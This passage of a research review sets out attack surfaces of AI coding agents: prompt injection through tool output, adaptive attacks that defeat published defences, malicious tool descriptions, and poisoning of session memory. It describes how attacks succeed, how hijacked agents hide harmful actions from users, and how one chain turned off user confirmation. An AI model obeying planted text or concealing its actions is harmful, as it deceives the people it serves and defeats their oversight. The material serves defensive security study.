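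Part of the reason is probably that attacks are easier to demonstrate, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defence has to hold up against people who know about it and adapt. Chu notes that most evaluations use a fixed set of attacks, and that defences usually do worse when the attacker can study them and try again. Chu also found that most evaluations don't report how often a defence blocks legitimate work. A filter that stops 95% of attacks but interrupts 40% of normal actions would be close to useless for the example team.

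The grades rate only the type of publication, so a grade A paper may show that a defence fails. A grade D vendor report on the exact version a team runs may be more useful to that team than a grade A study of another agent. The collection is small enough that a handful of new papers could change the pattern. It contains 14 peer-reviewed papers, five major preprints, three standards and industry documents, and a few blog posts and similar items.

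The grades therefore shouldn't be the only entry in the evidence column of a control-gap map, because the team would learn little about its own sandbox from "grade A".

Dehghantanha and Homayoun report that input filters and guardrails stop simple attacks, but that attackers can get around them. They report that strict formats for tool calls, isolation and human approval reduce the risk more dependably but don't guarantee safety.

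### Where the general catalogues put the five surfaces

OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common web vulnerabilities, released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with input from over 100 contributors. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) reported seven new techniques after investigating OpenClaw, an open-source agent that users control through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The table compares the two catalogues with Chu's layers.

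| Surface | Chu's layer | OWASP Top 10 entry | ATLAS techniques in MITRE's OpenClaw investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output | Tool execution | Agent Goal Hijack | LLM Prompt Injection (indirect) |
| Shell tool | Tool execution | Unexpected Code Execution | Escape to Host; Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation |
| Session memory | Memory | Memory & Context Poisoning | AI Agent Context Poisoning |
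| Credentials | No layer of their own | Identity and Privilege Abuse | AI Agent Tool Credential Harvesting; Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
| Observability | Governance | None by name | None (logging is only a mitigation) |

The matches are approximate. Agent Goal Hijack, for instance, describes the attacker's effect on the agent, and tool output is only one way to achieve it. OWASP illustrates the entry with hidden prompts that made AI assistants silently send data out. In the example team's table, this is the path from a source to a network request.

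Catalogues can also include problems that an inventory of tools and files misses. The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* listing from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, includes Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Going by its name, this entry applies to the approval gate, where an attacker could try to make a harmful command look routine to the developer approving it.

The catalogues agree least about logs. In MITRE's investigation, logging appears only once, as a mitigation for poisoned memory. A team that copied the table would record its log as a control and might never ask who can delete it. The clearest exception is MAESTRO, a threat-modelling framework from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body. It treats evaluation and observability as a separate layer, with threats that include poisoned monitoring data and leaks through monitoring tools.

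Chu is somewhere in between. The governance layer relies on the assumption that logs faithfully reflect what the agent intended, which is worth questioning. But the threats Chu lists for that layer are mainly unclear responsibility and misbehaving models, not attackers who edit log files. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider attackers who cover their tracks and also warn that a manipulated agent could inject hostile text into logs.

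For the example team's log, the most useful part of Chu's survey may be its proposed entry format. Each entry identifies the session, every memory entry the agent read and every tool output it used, with a trust label for each output. It also records who authorised the action and whether anyone can reverse it, and it carries a signature so that investigators can detect later changes. With such a log, an investigator could trace the note the assistant read on Tuesday to Monday's memory write, and from there to the hostile issue. However, the format stores hashes rather than text, so the team would still have to keep a separate copy of the issue. Chu has not tested the format.

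NIST is still adapting its controls to agents. Its *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assigns single-agent and multi-agent systems to a volume called IR 8605D, and NIST plans to finalise the whole series in 2027.

Anyone using these catalogues should record the edition alongside the identifier. Chu matches attacks to the 2023 edition of OWASP's older Top 10 for LLM applications, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the 2025 edition, so "LLM07" may not mean the same thing in both papers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun also list identifiers such as T1059 as ATLAS techniques, but that format belongs to ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. ATLAS identifiers begin with "AML".

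### Two published maps of OpenClaw

A general catalogue can't show what the attack surface map of a particular agent will look like. OpenClaw has two published maps, and both are instructive partly because of their omissions.

MITRE examined four cases, including exposed OpenClaw control interfaces, and paired each technique with a weakness in OpenClaw and a list of mitigations. The entry on memory is especially relevant to the example assistant. MITRE found that OpenClaw stored web page text, user commands and third-party extension output in the same way, without trust levels or expiry dates. It recommends six mitigations, including hardening the memory and separating the agent's components.

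MITRE lists no mitigation for malicious links, escape from the sandbox to the host machine, or changes to the agent's own configuration, only the note "Still Under Investigation". These three techniques are the main steps in one of its four cases. A researcher showed that when a user clicked on a malicious link, the page could change OpenClaw's configuration, escape the sandbox and run commands on the host. An attacker could also turn off user confirmation in the process. A patch can fix this flaw (CVE-2026-25253), but as of February 2026 MITRE had no general control to recommend for any step in the chain.

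MITRE's table is also weaker on controls than on attacks. Its "maturity" column records whether someone has demonstrated an attack or used it in practice, but no column records whether a mitigation works. MITRE recommends "Generative AI Guardrails" against six different techniques, a recommendation too vague to test. The table also doesn't identify what would enforce each mitigation. The example team could copy the attacks into its own map but would have to work out the controls itself.

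OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a community-maintained draft, is closer to a map of control gaps. It has five trust boundaries: access through chat channels, isolation between sessions, tool execution, external content, and the supply chain of downloadable extensions called skills. It lists six data flows with a protection for each, and 22 threats with a mitigation and residual risk for each. It ranks 13 of the threats by likelihood and impact.

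The draft states plainly that no sandbox separates an installed skill from the agent's own privileges. Its recommendations include encrypting stored tokens and restricting which web addresses the agent can fetch. The example team should be equally specific, because a developer can carry out and later test an instruction like "add token encryption at rest".

The ranking deserves less confidence. The project rates both command execution and credential theft through a skill as medium likelihood and critical impact, but it calls the theft a critical risk and command execution only a high one. Another pair of threats with identical ratings also has different risk levels. There may be good reasons for this, but the ranks evidently reflect judgement as well as the two ratings.

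Other teams shouldn't copy OpenClaw's threat ranking. It puts direct prompt injection above indirect injection, which may suit an agent that receives messages through public chat apps. The example assistant takes requests only from its own developers but reads issues written by strangers, so its team should probably rank indirect injection first.

OpenClaw's protections also differ in what enforces them. OpenClaw wraps fetched text in randomly chosen tags and adds a security notice, but both measures work only if the model complies. Ordinary code enforces its restrictions on web requests.

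The main omission is memory. None of the six data flows includes memory files or transcripts, although agents write to both and may read them back later. Transcripts appear only as a logging feature inside the session boundary. The project also maps all 22 threats to a total of nine ATLAS techniques, none of which is memory poisoning. A threat filed under another technique could still involve memory, but the map has no separate path for memory. This gap is serious because MITRE counts memory poisoning among the techniques already demonstrated.

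The likely cause is that the flows are drawn to follow messages from a chat channel to the agent, out to tools and websites, and back to the user. An attack stored in a file between two sessions falls outside these flows. The example team avoided this problem by listing the memory file as both a source and a sink.

But the example team's own list of four sinks also omits changes to the assistant's configuration, one of the techniques for which MITRE had no mitigation. OpenClaw's map proposes verifying the configuration's integrity, but the threat this would address is among the nine it doesn't rank. If the shell can edit the file that controls the approval gate, an attacker who gets one command approved can remove the gate for all later commands. The team should add a row for "any source → the agent's configuration". A sensible control would be to store that file where the shell's operating-system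 account can't write to it.

The team should also add a row for installed tools and packages. MITRE found that OpenClaw's third-party skills ran with the agent's full privileges and could write directly to its memory. As with Codex, the team's shell sandbox may not cover these tools. The gap column should read "missing" for both new rows until the team chooses a control for each and checks that it is in place.

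## Experiments on tool output

Threat catalogues list indirect prompt injection as a danger to agents like the example assistant, but estimating how often it works requires an experiment. Most published experiments follow the same plan. Researchers give an agent an ordinary user task, such as finding out why the checkout page crashes. They plant text in the result of a tool the agent will call, for instance in the body of an issue. They choose a goal for the attacker, such as getting the assistant to publish a private file in a pull request. Then they run the agent and record two scores.

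The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The other score is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, whether or not it is under attack. Researchers need both, because an agent that refused to open any issue would have an ASR of 0% but be useless.

The best-known example of this design is AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 user tasks involving everyday tools such as chat channels, calendars and cloud files, and a set of ready-made attacks. By 2025 several defences had cut the success rate of those attacks to 1% or 2%, so a low success rate is now weak evidence that an agent is secure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) notes that AgentDojo also leaves out coding agents and agents that operate a graphical interface.

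Newer benchmarks also stop being useful over time. According to the Japanese news digest TechFeed, Anthropic stopped using the Agent Red Teaming benchmark because its Claude models had nearly saturated it. The replacement, which Anthropic built with the security firm Gray Swan and two government institutes, has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* explains that the firm keeps the items in its own benchmarks private so that they stay out of training data. The other way to keep a benchmark useful is to pay people to invent new attacks.

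### The 2026 arena

Dziemian and colleagues ran a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, a participant wrote the text for one fixed spot, such as an email, a code comment or a pull request description. The attack had to succeed within a single agent turn.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks to succeed. Code checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model scored whether the agent's final reply hid this from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded less often in coding scenarios (2.5%) than in scenarios with other tools (4.8%), which is slightly encouraging for the example team.

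OpenClaw's *Execution (AML.TA0005)* cites the 0.5% and 8.5% figures and lists the robustness of frontier models among the current mitigations for prompt injection. It correctly notes that an attack counts as successful only if the agent both takes the harmful action and conceals it, so an agent that deletes a database and then admits it counts as having resisted. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 23.7% of the harmful actions were also judged to be concealed, which implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. A team that mainly wants to avoid the deletion should use the 2% figure rather than 0.5%.

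The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the response and decide whether to submit it for judging. They submitted about a quarter of their attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Some of the rules favoured the attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. A stranger filing an issue against the example team's project would know much less. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Other rules made the attackers' job harder by preventing them from following up on a partial success.

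Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, so an attacker who can beat the strongest model can often reuse the same attacks on other models. None of the attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A defender therefore learns very little by testing a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one. One family of near-identical attacks, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

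### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks against each of 12 published defences, whereas the arena didn't ask anyone to defeat a particular defence. Most of the 12 had reported attack success rates near zero. Ten are defences against prompt injection, and the other two are meant to stop users from getting forbidden content out of a model.

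Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks run in a loop. A program proposes several candidate texts, scores how close each came to the goal, and uses the promising ones to propose the next batch. In one version a language model rewrites the candidates, and in another the attacking model learns from the scores. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

| Defence against injection | How it works | ASR of the adaptive attack |
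|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Special markers separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | The harness repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on example attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on example attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector screens text | Above 90% |
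| PIGuard | A separate detector screens text | 71% |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request exposes planted instructions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

The remaining injection defence, Data Sentinel, prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and treats failure as a sign of an attack. The attackers got past it every time.

Before the adaptive attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, and MetaSecAlign had reportedly let through 2%. On a subset of scenarios tried by both the automated search and the human participants, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded every time.

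These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks and attacks for different defences. They also gave the attackers generous resources. Against the detectors, for example, the search used the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger filing issues normally can't see. They argue that a defence should withstand an attacker who knows how it works. That is the usual standard in security, and it seems right for a control that many teams will install from the same public repository, because attackers can install it too and practise against it.

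### How 0.5% and 95% can both be true

The arena rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the adaptive rate is closer to the share of targets for which a long search found a working attack. Even within the arena, these two ways of counting give very different results. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, yet participants found at least one working attack in 13 (35%) of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results.

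The models and attackers also differ. Nasr and colleagues tested their defences on models such as Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst rate in the arena. Two more tests cover Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, and Anthropic tested the model in its own browser extension, with added safeguards, against an attacker who had 100 attempts per environment.

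| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Attempts that did the harm and hid it | 0.5% |
| Arena | Scenarios with at least one success | 35% |
| Replay of arena attacks | Attacks that had already beaten some model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success on the first attempt | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test | Attacks by an adaptive attacker | About 1% |

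Anyone who quotes a single ASR for a model has picked one of these rows.

A small rate per attempt also adds up. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$P(n) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With $p = 0.005$, an attacker who files ten hostile issues has a 5% chance of at least one success. The chance rises to 39% with 100 issues, passes 50% at the 139th, and reaches 99% by the 1,000th. Filing an issue takes almost no effort, so an open-source project could plausibly receive 100 hostile ones.

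Independence here means that every attempt has the same 0.5% chance of success, whatever happened in the others. This is rarely quite true. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's tasks can be hijacked 5% of the time and the other nine are immune. The average is still 0.5%, but an attacker who picks one task at random and tries it 100 times has only a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because nine times out of ten the chosen task is immune.

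Measured success rates also fall below the formula's predictions. The Decoder reports a first-attempt success rate of 4.7% in the Gray Swan benchmark, rising to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two rates would be 38% and 99%. The formula therefore overstates the danger from attackers who just keep trying, but it can understate the danger from attackers who learn from each failure, as Nasr and colleagues do in their search.

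### The newest models

Developers have improved these numbers considerably. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, in which attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15. For the previous version, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. On the same benchmark, attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts.

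The card also reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, but the conclusion in the title of The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is premature. Zero successes in 129 independent trials is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true attack success rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers can also choose scenarios that the testers didn't think of.

Results for the same model can vary widely with the agent's task. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a constrained coding environment, according to VentureBeat. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. The coding result is somewhat reassuring for the example team, as long as its assistant doesn't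 also operate a browser.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, the model resisted 99.99% of direct injections but 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for the earlier GPT-5.6. A team that reads only the headline robustness figure may be seeing results for the kind of attack it has least reason to worry about.

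Gray Swan's tracker, launched in late 2026, lets people compare models without relying on their developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on prompt injection, with an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If the example team switched its assistant to a cheaper model, it could undo years of progress even if nothing else in the design changed, so the evidence column of its map should also record the model version.

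### When the tool itself is hostile

All of these experiments assume legitimate tools that pass on hostile text. *Les Dissonances*, which Li, Cui and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, studies a malicious tool already installed next to legitimate ones.

The attack exploits the way an agent chooses its tools. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the agent at step $i$ selects

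$$T_i = \mathrm{select}(S_i, D)$$

where $S_i$ is the conversation so far and $D$ is the set of all the tool descriptions. Anyone who writes one of those descriptions has some influence over the choice. The malicious tool's description might claim that it prepares the input for a popular search tool. The agent then calls it just before the search, and it may even do what it promises. But it also sees the user's query, which it can send to its owner, and it can change the query so that the search returns something else. Li and colleagues call the first of these harvesting and the second polluting.

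They built a scanner, Chord, that automatically generates such malicious tools and tries them on a test agent. They ran it on 66 real tools from the repositories of LangChain and Llama-Index, two popular frameworks for building agents. A malicious tool could insert itself next to at least 75% of them. Of the tools where that worked, 72% were open to harvesting and 68% to polluting, or a little over half of all 66 in each case.

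The 75% is the share of tools that a malicious tool in the same agent could exploit. Most of these tools probably have no bug that their developers could fix, and the figure doesn't estimate how many malicious tools exist. The assumption that an agent could load one is fairly realistic, though, because LangChain's documentation recommends importing whole sets of tools and some repositories accept submissions without any review.

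Li and colleagues tested four earlier protections and found them ineffective. Filtering issue text wouldn't help either, because the attack arrives in a tool description. The malicious tool can also load its description from the attacker's server, so the description may look harmless when someone reviews it. For the "installed tools" row of its map, the example team could install tools one at a time, save each reviewed description, and have the harness refuse any tool whose description has changed. That would stop an attacker from changing the description after review, but a reviewer could still miss one that was misleading from the start.

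### Controls that rely on a model

*Marking or wrapping external content*, as OpenClaw does, reduces task completion less than any other control. It adds a little text and blocks no action, so the agent completes almost as many tasks as it would without it, but only the model enforces it. Many of the attacks that beat Prompt Sandwiching presented the harmful step as something the user's task required. Marking does little against these attacks, because a model may correctly identify a sentence as external and still accept what it says. OpenClaw's developers call their wrapper "soft guidance" that an adaptive attacker can erode.

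*Classifiers* are separate models that screen text before the agent reads it. The harness reliably removes whatever the classifier flags, so the weak point is that the classifier can misclassify text. VentureBeat reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines the PromptGuard 2 classifier with a second model that audits the agent's behaviour, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues beat PromptGuard on its own more than 90% of the time.

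A classifier can also keep the agent from completing its tasks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test on the small model Qwen3-4B in which the classifier PromptGuard blocked most attacks, but the agent finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time because PromptGuard discarded the whole document, including the data the agent needed. The example assistant would lose a customer's entire crash report because of one suspicious line. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, which seems fair as long as nobody relies on one to protect a cloud key.

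*Training the model* to resist injection is the main reason for the low rates in recent system cards. Again, only the model enforces this control. Most teams use a model trained by another company, so they can apply this control only by choosing one that resists injection well.

More training attacks don't necessarily make a model safer. In an experiment covered by Help Net Security, researchers used two automated tools to collect attacks on Qwen3-4B, then retrained the model separately on each collection. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other. The sample is small, and the researchers chose tasks with known weaknesses, but three of their four set-ups showed the same pattern. They attribute it to the larger collection containing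 mostly rewordings of a few tricks.

The paper's own method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, while attackers who kept rewriting their attacks for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks. Without an attack, the trained model completed 64.95% of its tasks, compared with 61.86% before training. That looks like a difference of three of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which is too small to conclude that the training improved performance, though it does not appear to have reduced it.

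### Controls in ordinary code

*Separating planning from untrusted data* prevents any model that has read untrusted text from making some decisions. The best-known design is CaMeL, from *Defeating prompt injections by design* (2025) by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't call tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program.

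Suppose a developer asks the example assistant to read issue 212 and send its author a thank-you note. The program fetches the issue, extracts the author's address and sends the note. If the issue also contains an instruction to attach the cloud key, the instruction has no effect, because no step in the program attaches anything and the model that read the issue has no tools. The attacker can still give a false address, and the note will then go to the wrong person.

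A fixed plan works well when the user's request determines the steps. It works badly for debugging, where the assistant often can't know its second command until it has seen the result of the first. A fixed plan would rule out some of those tasks, and revising the plan after each result lets untrusted text influence it again. The drop in completed tasks therefore depends heavily on the kind of work, and a coding team should expect a larger drop than an office assistant's users would.

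Dziemian and colleagues conclude from the arena that agents need architectural defences like these in addition to better models. Nasr and colleagues didn't attack any of these defences, so their 90% rates aren't evidence against CaMeL, or evidence that its implementation would withstand the same attacks. A mistake in the interpreter or in a policy would be an ordinary software bug, which developers can at least find and fix.

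A harness can combine *information-flow labels* with such a plan, as CaMeL does, or use them alone. The harness labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it. Anything computed from several pieces gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. A rule at each sink then blocks data with certain labels. For the example assistant, one rule might be that no value derived from an issue can determine the destination of a network request, and another that nothing derived from private code can leave the company.

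Because the same model reads everything, once an issue is in the input, the harness has to label every later output "untrusted". A strict rule would then block every credentialed call for the rest of the session. The practical remedy is to read untrusted content in a separate model call that can return only a narrow result, such as a line number or a yes or no. OpenClaw's developers similarly recommend separate execution contexts for wrapped content, but they don't list this as a current mitigation.

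Labels also have to be saved with the text in the memory file, or planted text will be treated as trusted when the assistant reads it back. Labels can't prevent bad answers that break no data-flow rules. For example, if an issue misleads the assistant about the cause of a crash, its patch may be wrong.

The harness enforces the pause in *confirmation of sensitive actions*, but the protection comes from the attention of the person who approves. OpenClaw's developers rate the remaining risk of manipulated tool arguments as high because the mitigation "relies on user judgment". Confirmation needn't reduce the number of completed tasks, though it takes developers' time. Approval of shell commands has further weaknesses.

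The arena's results on concealment suggest an easy improvement. Since a hijacked agent will often give its user an innocent account of what it did, the harness should show the developer the actual call awaiting approval, with its destination and arguments, instead of the model's description of it. If the team has labels, the harness should also show which strangers' text the assistant had read by then.

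## Experiments on session memory

In the experiments on tool output, the hostile text and the harmful action usually occurred in the same session. Memory lets an attacker split them across sessions, as when the example assistant saves a "lesson" from a hostile issue on Monday and follows it on Tuesday. If the lesson is a false address for uploading crash data, anyone who checks Monday's session will find one small write to a file the assistant is supposed to write to. Tuesday's session contains no issue or web page, so a check for untrusted input will find nothing unless it counts the memory file as untrusted.

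### The life of a memory entry

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, describe memory with two functions. If $M$ is the agent's memory, $\delta$ some new information and $x$ a later task, then

$$M' = \Phi_{upd}(M, \delta), \qquad R = \Phi_{ret}(M', x)$$

The update function determines what the agent keeps. The retrieval function picks the text $R$ that enters the model's input along with the task. An attack has to get through both and then persuade the model, so

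$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{stored}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

Some agents save a note to memory only when the user asks, some save whatever the model considers useful, and some save every message automatically. If the memory is an ordinary file, a shell command or an installed package may also be able to write to it.

Memory systems may store the original text, a summary, a list of extracted facts or a record of how the agent completed a task. A harness usually loads an entire memory file at the start of a session. Larger stores hold many separate notes, and the harness retrieves only the few that most resemble the current request.

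The last difference is how much authority each kind of memory has. A retrieved note looks to the model like something the agent learned or the user prefers. A compacted summary, which replaces a conversation that has grown too long, looks like the agent's own account of events. Standing instruction files such as AGENTS.md have the most authority because they are written to direct the agent's behavior.

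### Getting a false note stored

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, the best-known attack on memory, which needs only an ordinary user's access. It works on agents that save each question with the reasoning that answered it and later show the model similar saved cases as examples.

One agent in the experiments answered questions about hospital patients. The attacker asked about patient A and added a claim that A's data was now under patient B's number. The agent reasoned as if the claim were true, and the harness saved the exchange. Over several more questions, the attacker shortened the claim and finally removed it, while the agent copied its own earlier examples and kept substituting B's number for A's. The store now contained normal-looking questions about patient A, answered with B's data.

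Across all datasets, the agents produced the reasoning the attacker wanted for 98.2% of the attack questions, a figure that Chu's survey repeats. They answered 76.8% of later questions on the attacked subject incorrectly. Two of the three agents saved every exchange automatically, so the 98.2% mostly measures how often a model goes along with a false claim from its own user.

MINJA also requires a memory that several users share. The example team's developers share one, but strangers can't question the assistant, so only an insider or someone with a stolen account could use this attack.

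Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested office assistants that read email and calendar invitations. The attacker could not talk to the agent or access its memory directly, and could only send something to its user, such as an email claiming that a colleague's address had changed. They tried 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four low-cost models, after filling each memory with five simulated days of work. The agents stored about 98% of the false notes, and the notes changed the agents' later behaviour about 60% of the time. This setup is the closest match to the example assistant, though the study didn't test code repositories.

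Prompt-injection filters did badly here because the notes didn't need to contain commands. A GPT model that screened the messages for injection caught 85% of those phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as facts or polite requests. DataFilter, the defence from the 2025 paper of that name, caught none of either kind.

Summarising text before storing it gives partial protection. When Xu and colleagues added a summarising step, the share of malicious instructions that reached memory fell from nearly 100% to between 61% and 64%, but every instruction that got through still worked. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that MINJA is less effective against systems that select and rewrite what they store, and presents an attack designed to survive the rewriting. These results are the nearest evidence on compacted summaries, and they suggest that compaction would accidentally remove some planted instructions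 and keep others with no sign of where they came from.

### Does a full memory dilute the attack?

An attack is easier when the memory is empty, because the harness has no other notes to retrieve instead of the false one. Dong and colleagues began with four records in the medical agent's memory and none in the other two agents', then mixed the attack questions with 30 or 50 harmless ones. When they raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. On a second set it fell only from 95.6% to 88.9%, and on a shopping task it hardly changed.

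Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues found a much larger effect in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026). With GPT-4o-mini, MINJA succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty and 6.67% of the time when it already held six legitimate records. *SMSR* (2026) gives a formal bound on this dilution. Yet when Xu and colleagues put one malicious record among 100 harmless ones, their attack still succeeded 91.7% to 100% of the time.

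These results probably conflict less than they seem to. Old notes dilute an attack only if the harness would retrieve them for the same request. In the study by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, two of the six records concerned the patient under attack, and the attacker had planted only two records to compete for three retrieval slots. The researchers also tested only one pair of patients, so 6.67% is a weak basis for a general claim.

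Dilution at the retrieval step does not protect the example assistant, because its harness loads the whole memory file. A false note is therefore in the model's input every time, however many true notes surround it.

### What a stored note can do

Xu and colleagues tested whether a note in an agent's memory could change which tools it uses. They took 36 tools each from the LangChain and LlamaIndex frameworks and gave the agent a safe and a risky version of each tool. An attacker then told the agent, in ordinary conversation, to prefer the risky version. The researchers cleared the conversation before the next task, so the instruction could carry over only through memory.

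With a false note in memory, the agents chose the risky tool in at least 35 of 36 trials in every combination of model and framework. They never did so with an empty memory or a harmless note. Getting an agent to perform safety-critical steps in the wrong order was harder, and worked 53% to 69% of the time. The effect lasted for more than 30 rounds of conversation. An agent that was told it had made a mistake relapsed as soon as a later task retrieved the note. Correcting the agent in chat leaves the note in memory, so a developer who finds a false note has to delete it.

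This attacker had the same access as the user, though, and memory is meant to make the model follow a user's stored preferences. The default system prompt also included a sentence instructing the model to put stored preferences above its guidelines. Removing that sentence lowered the success rate only to 94.4% for two of the three models and left the third at 100%.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, attacked a live installation of OpenClaw connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe (in test mode) and local files. They divided its persistent state into knowledge (the memory file), identity (files about the owner, the agent's character and its rules) and capability (installed skills). They poisoned each part separately and tried to cause 12 harmful outcomes, from leaking a passport scan to refunding every recent payment. The table gives the attack success rate.

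| Part poisoned | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% |

These rates apply to a well-placed attacker. The researchers could prompt the agent to edit its own files or install a skill for it. They also wrote the later request to fit the planted note. For example, after planting a habit of issuing refunds, they asked for "the usual refund pass". A real attacker would have to wait for the owner to say something similar.

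In the knowledge row, Opus 4.6 did the harm 80% of the time when a false fact was in the memory file, and 40% of the time when the attacker had only stated one earlier in the same conversation. The two rates were nearly the same for GPT-5.4 (85.0% and 83.3%), but the averages over the four models were about 91% and 70%. Models therefore seem to give a claim more weight because it comes from memory, which is a risk when anyone can get a claim into memory.

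The capability row combines two different attacks. Opus 4.6 almost never followed hostile instructions in a skill's documentation (3.3%), but it ran hidden code in a skill's scripts every time, because it didn't read the scripts first. A stronger model would do little to reduce the risk in the "installed tools" row of the example team's map.

| Experiment | Attacker's access | Memory before the attack | False notes stored | Later effect |
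|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Asks questions of a shared agent | Empty or four records, plus 30–50 harmless questions | 98.2% | 76.8% |
| Torres and colleagues | Sends emails and invitations | Five simulated workdays | About 98% | About 60% |
| Xu and colleagues (tool choice) | Converses with the agent | Empty | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Wang and colleagues (memory file) | Prompts the agent to edit its files | Not reported | 75–100% | 80–100% once stored |

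None of these experiments estimates how often attackers poison memory in practice. The nearest evidence from real attacks concerns capability. Wang and colleagues cite two reports of malicious skills on ClawHub, a public source of OpenClaw skills, and one of the reports counted 341 such skills.

### Standing instruction files

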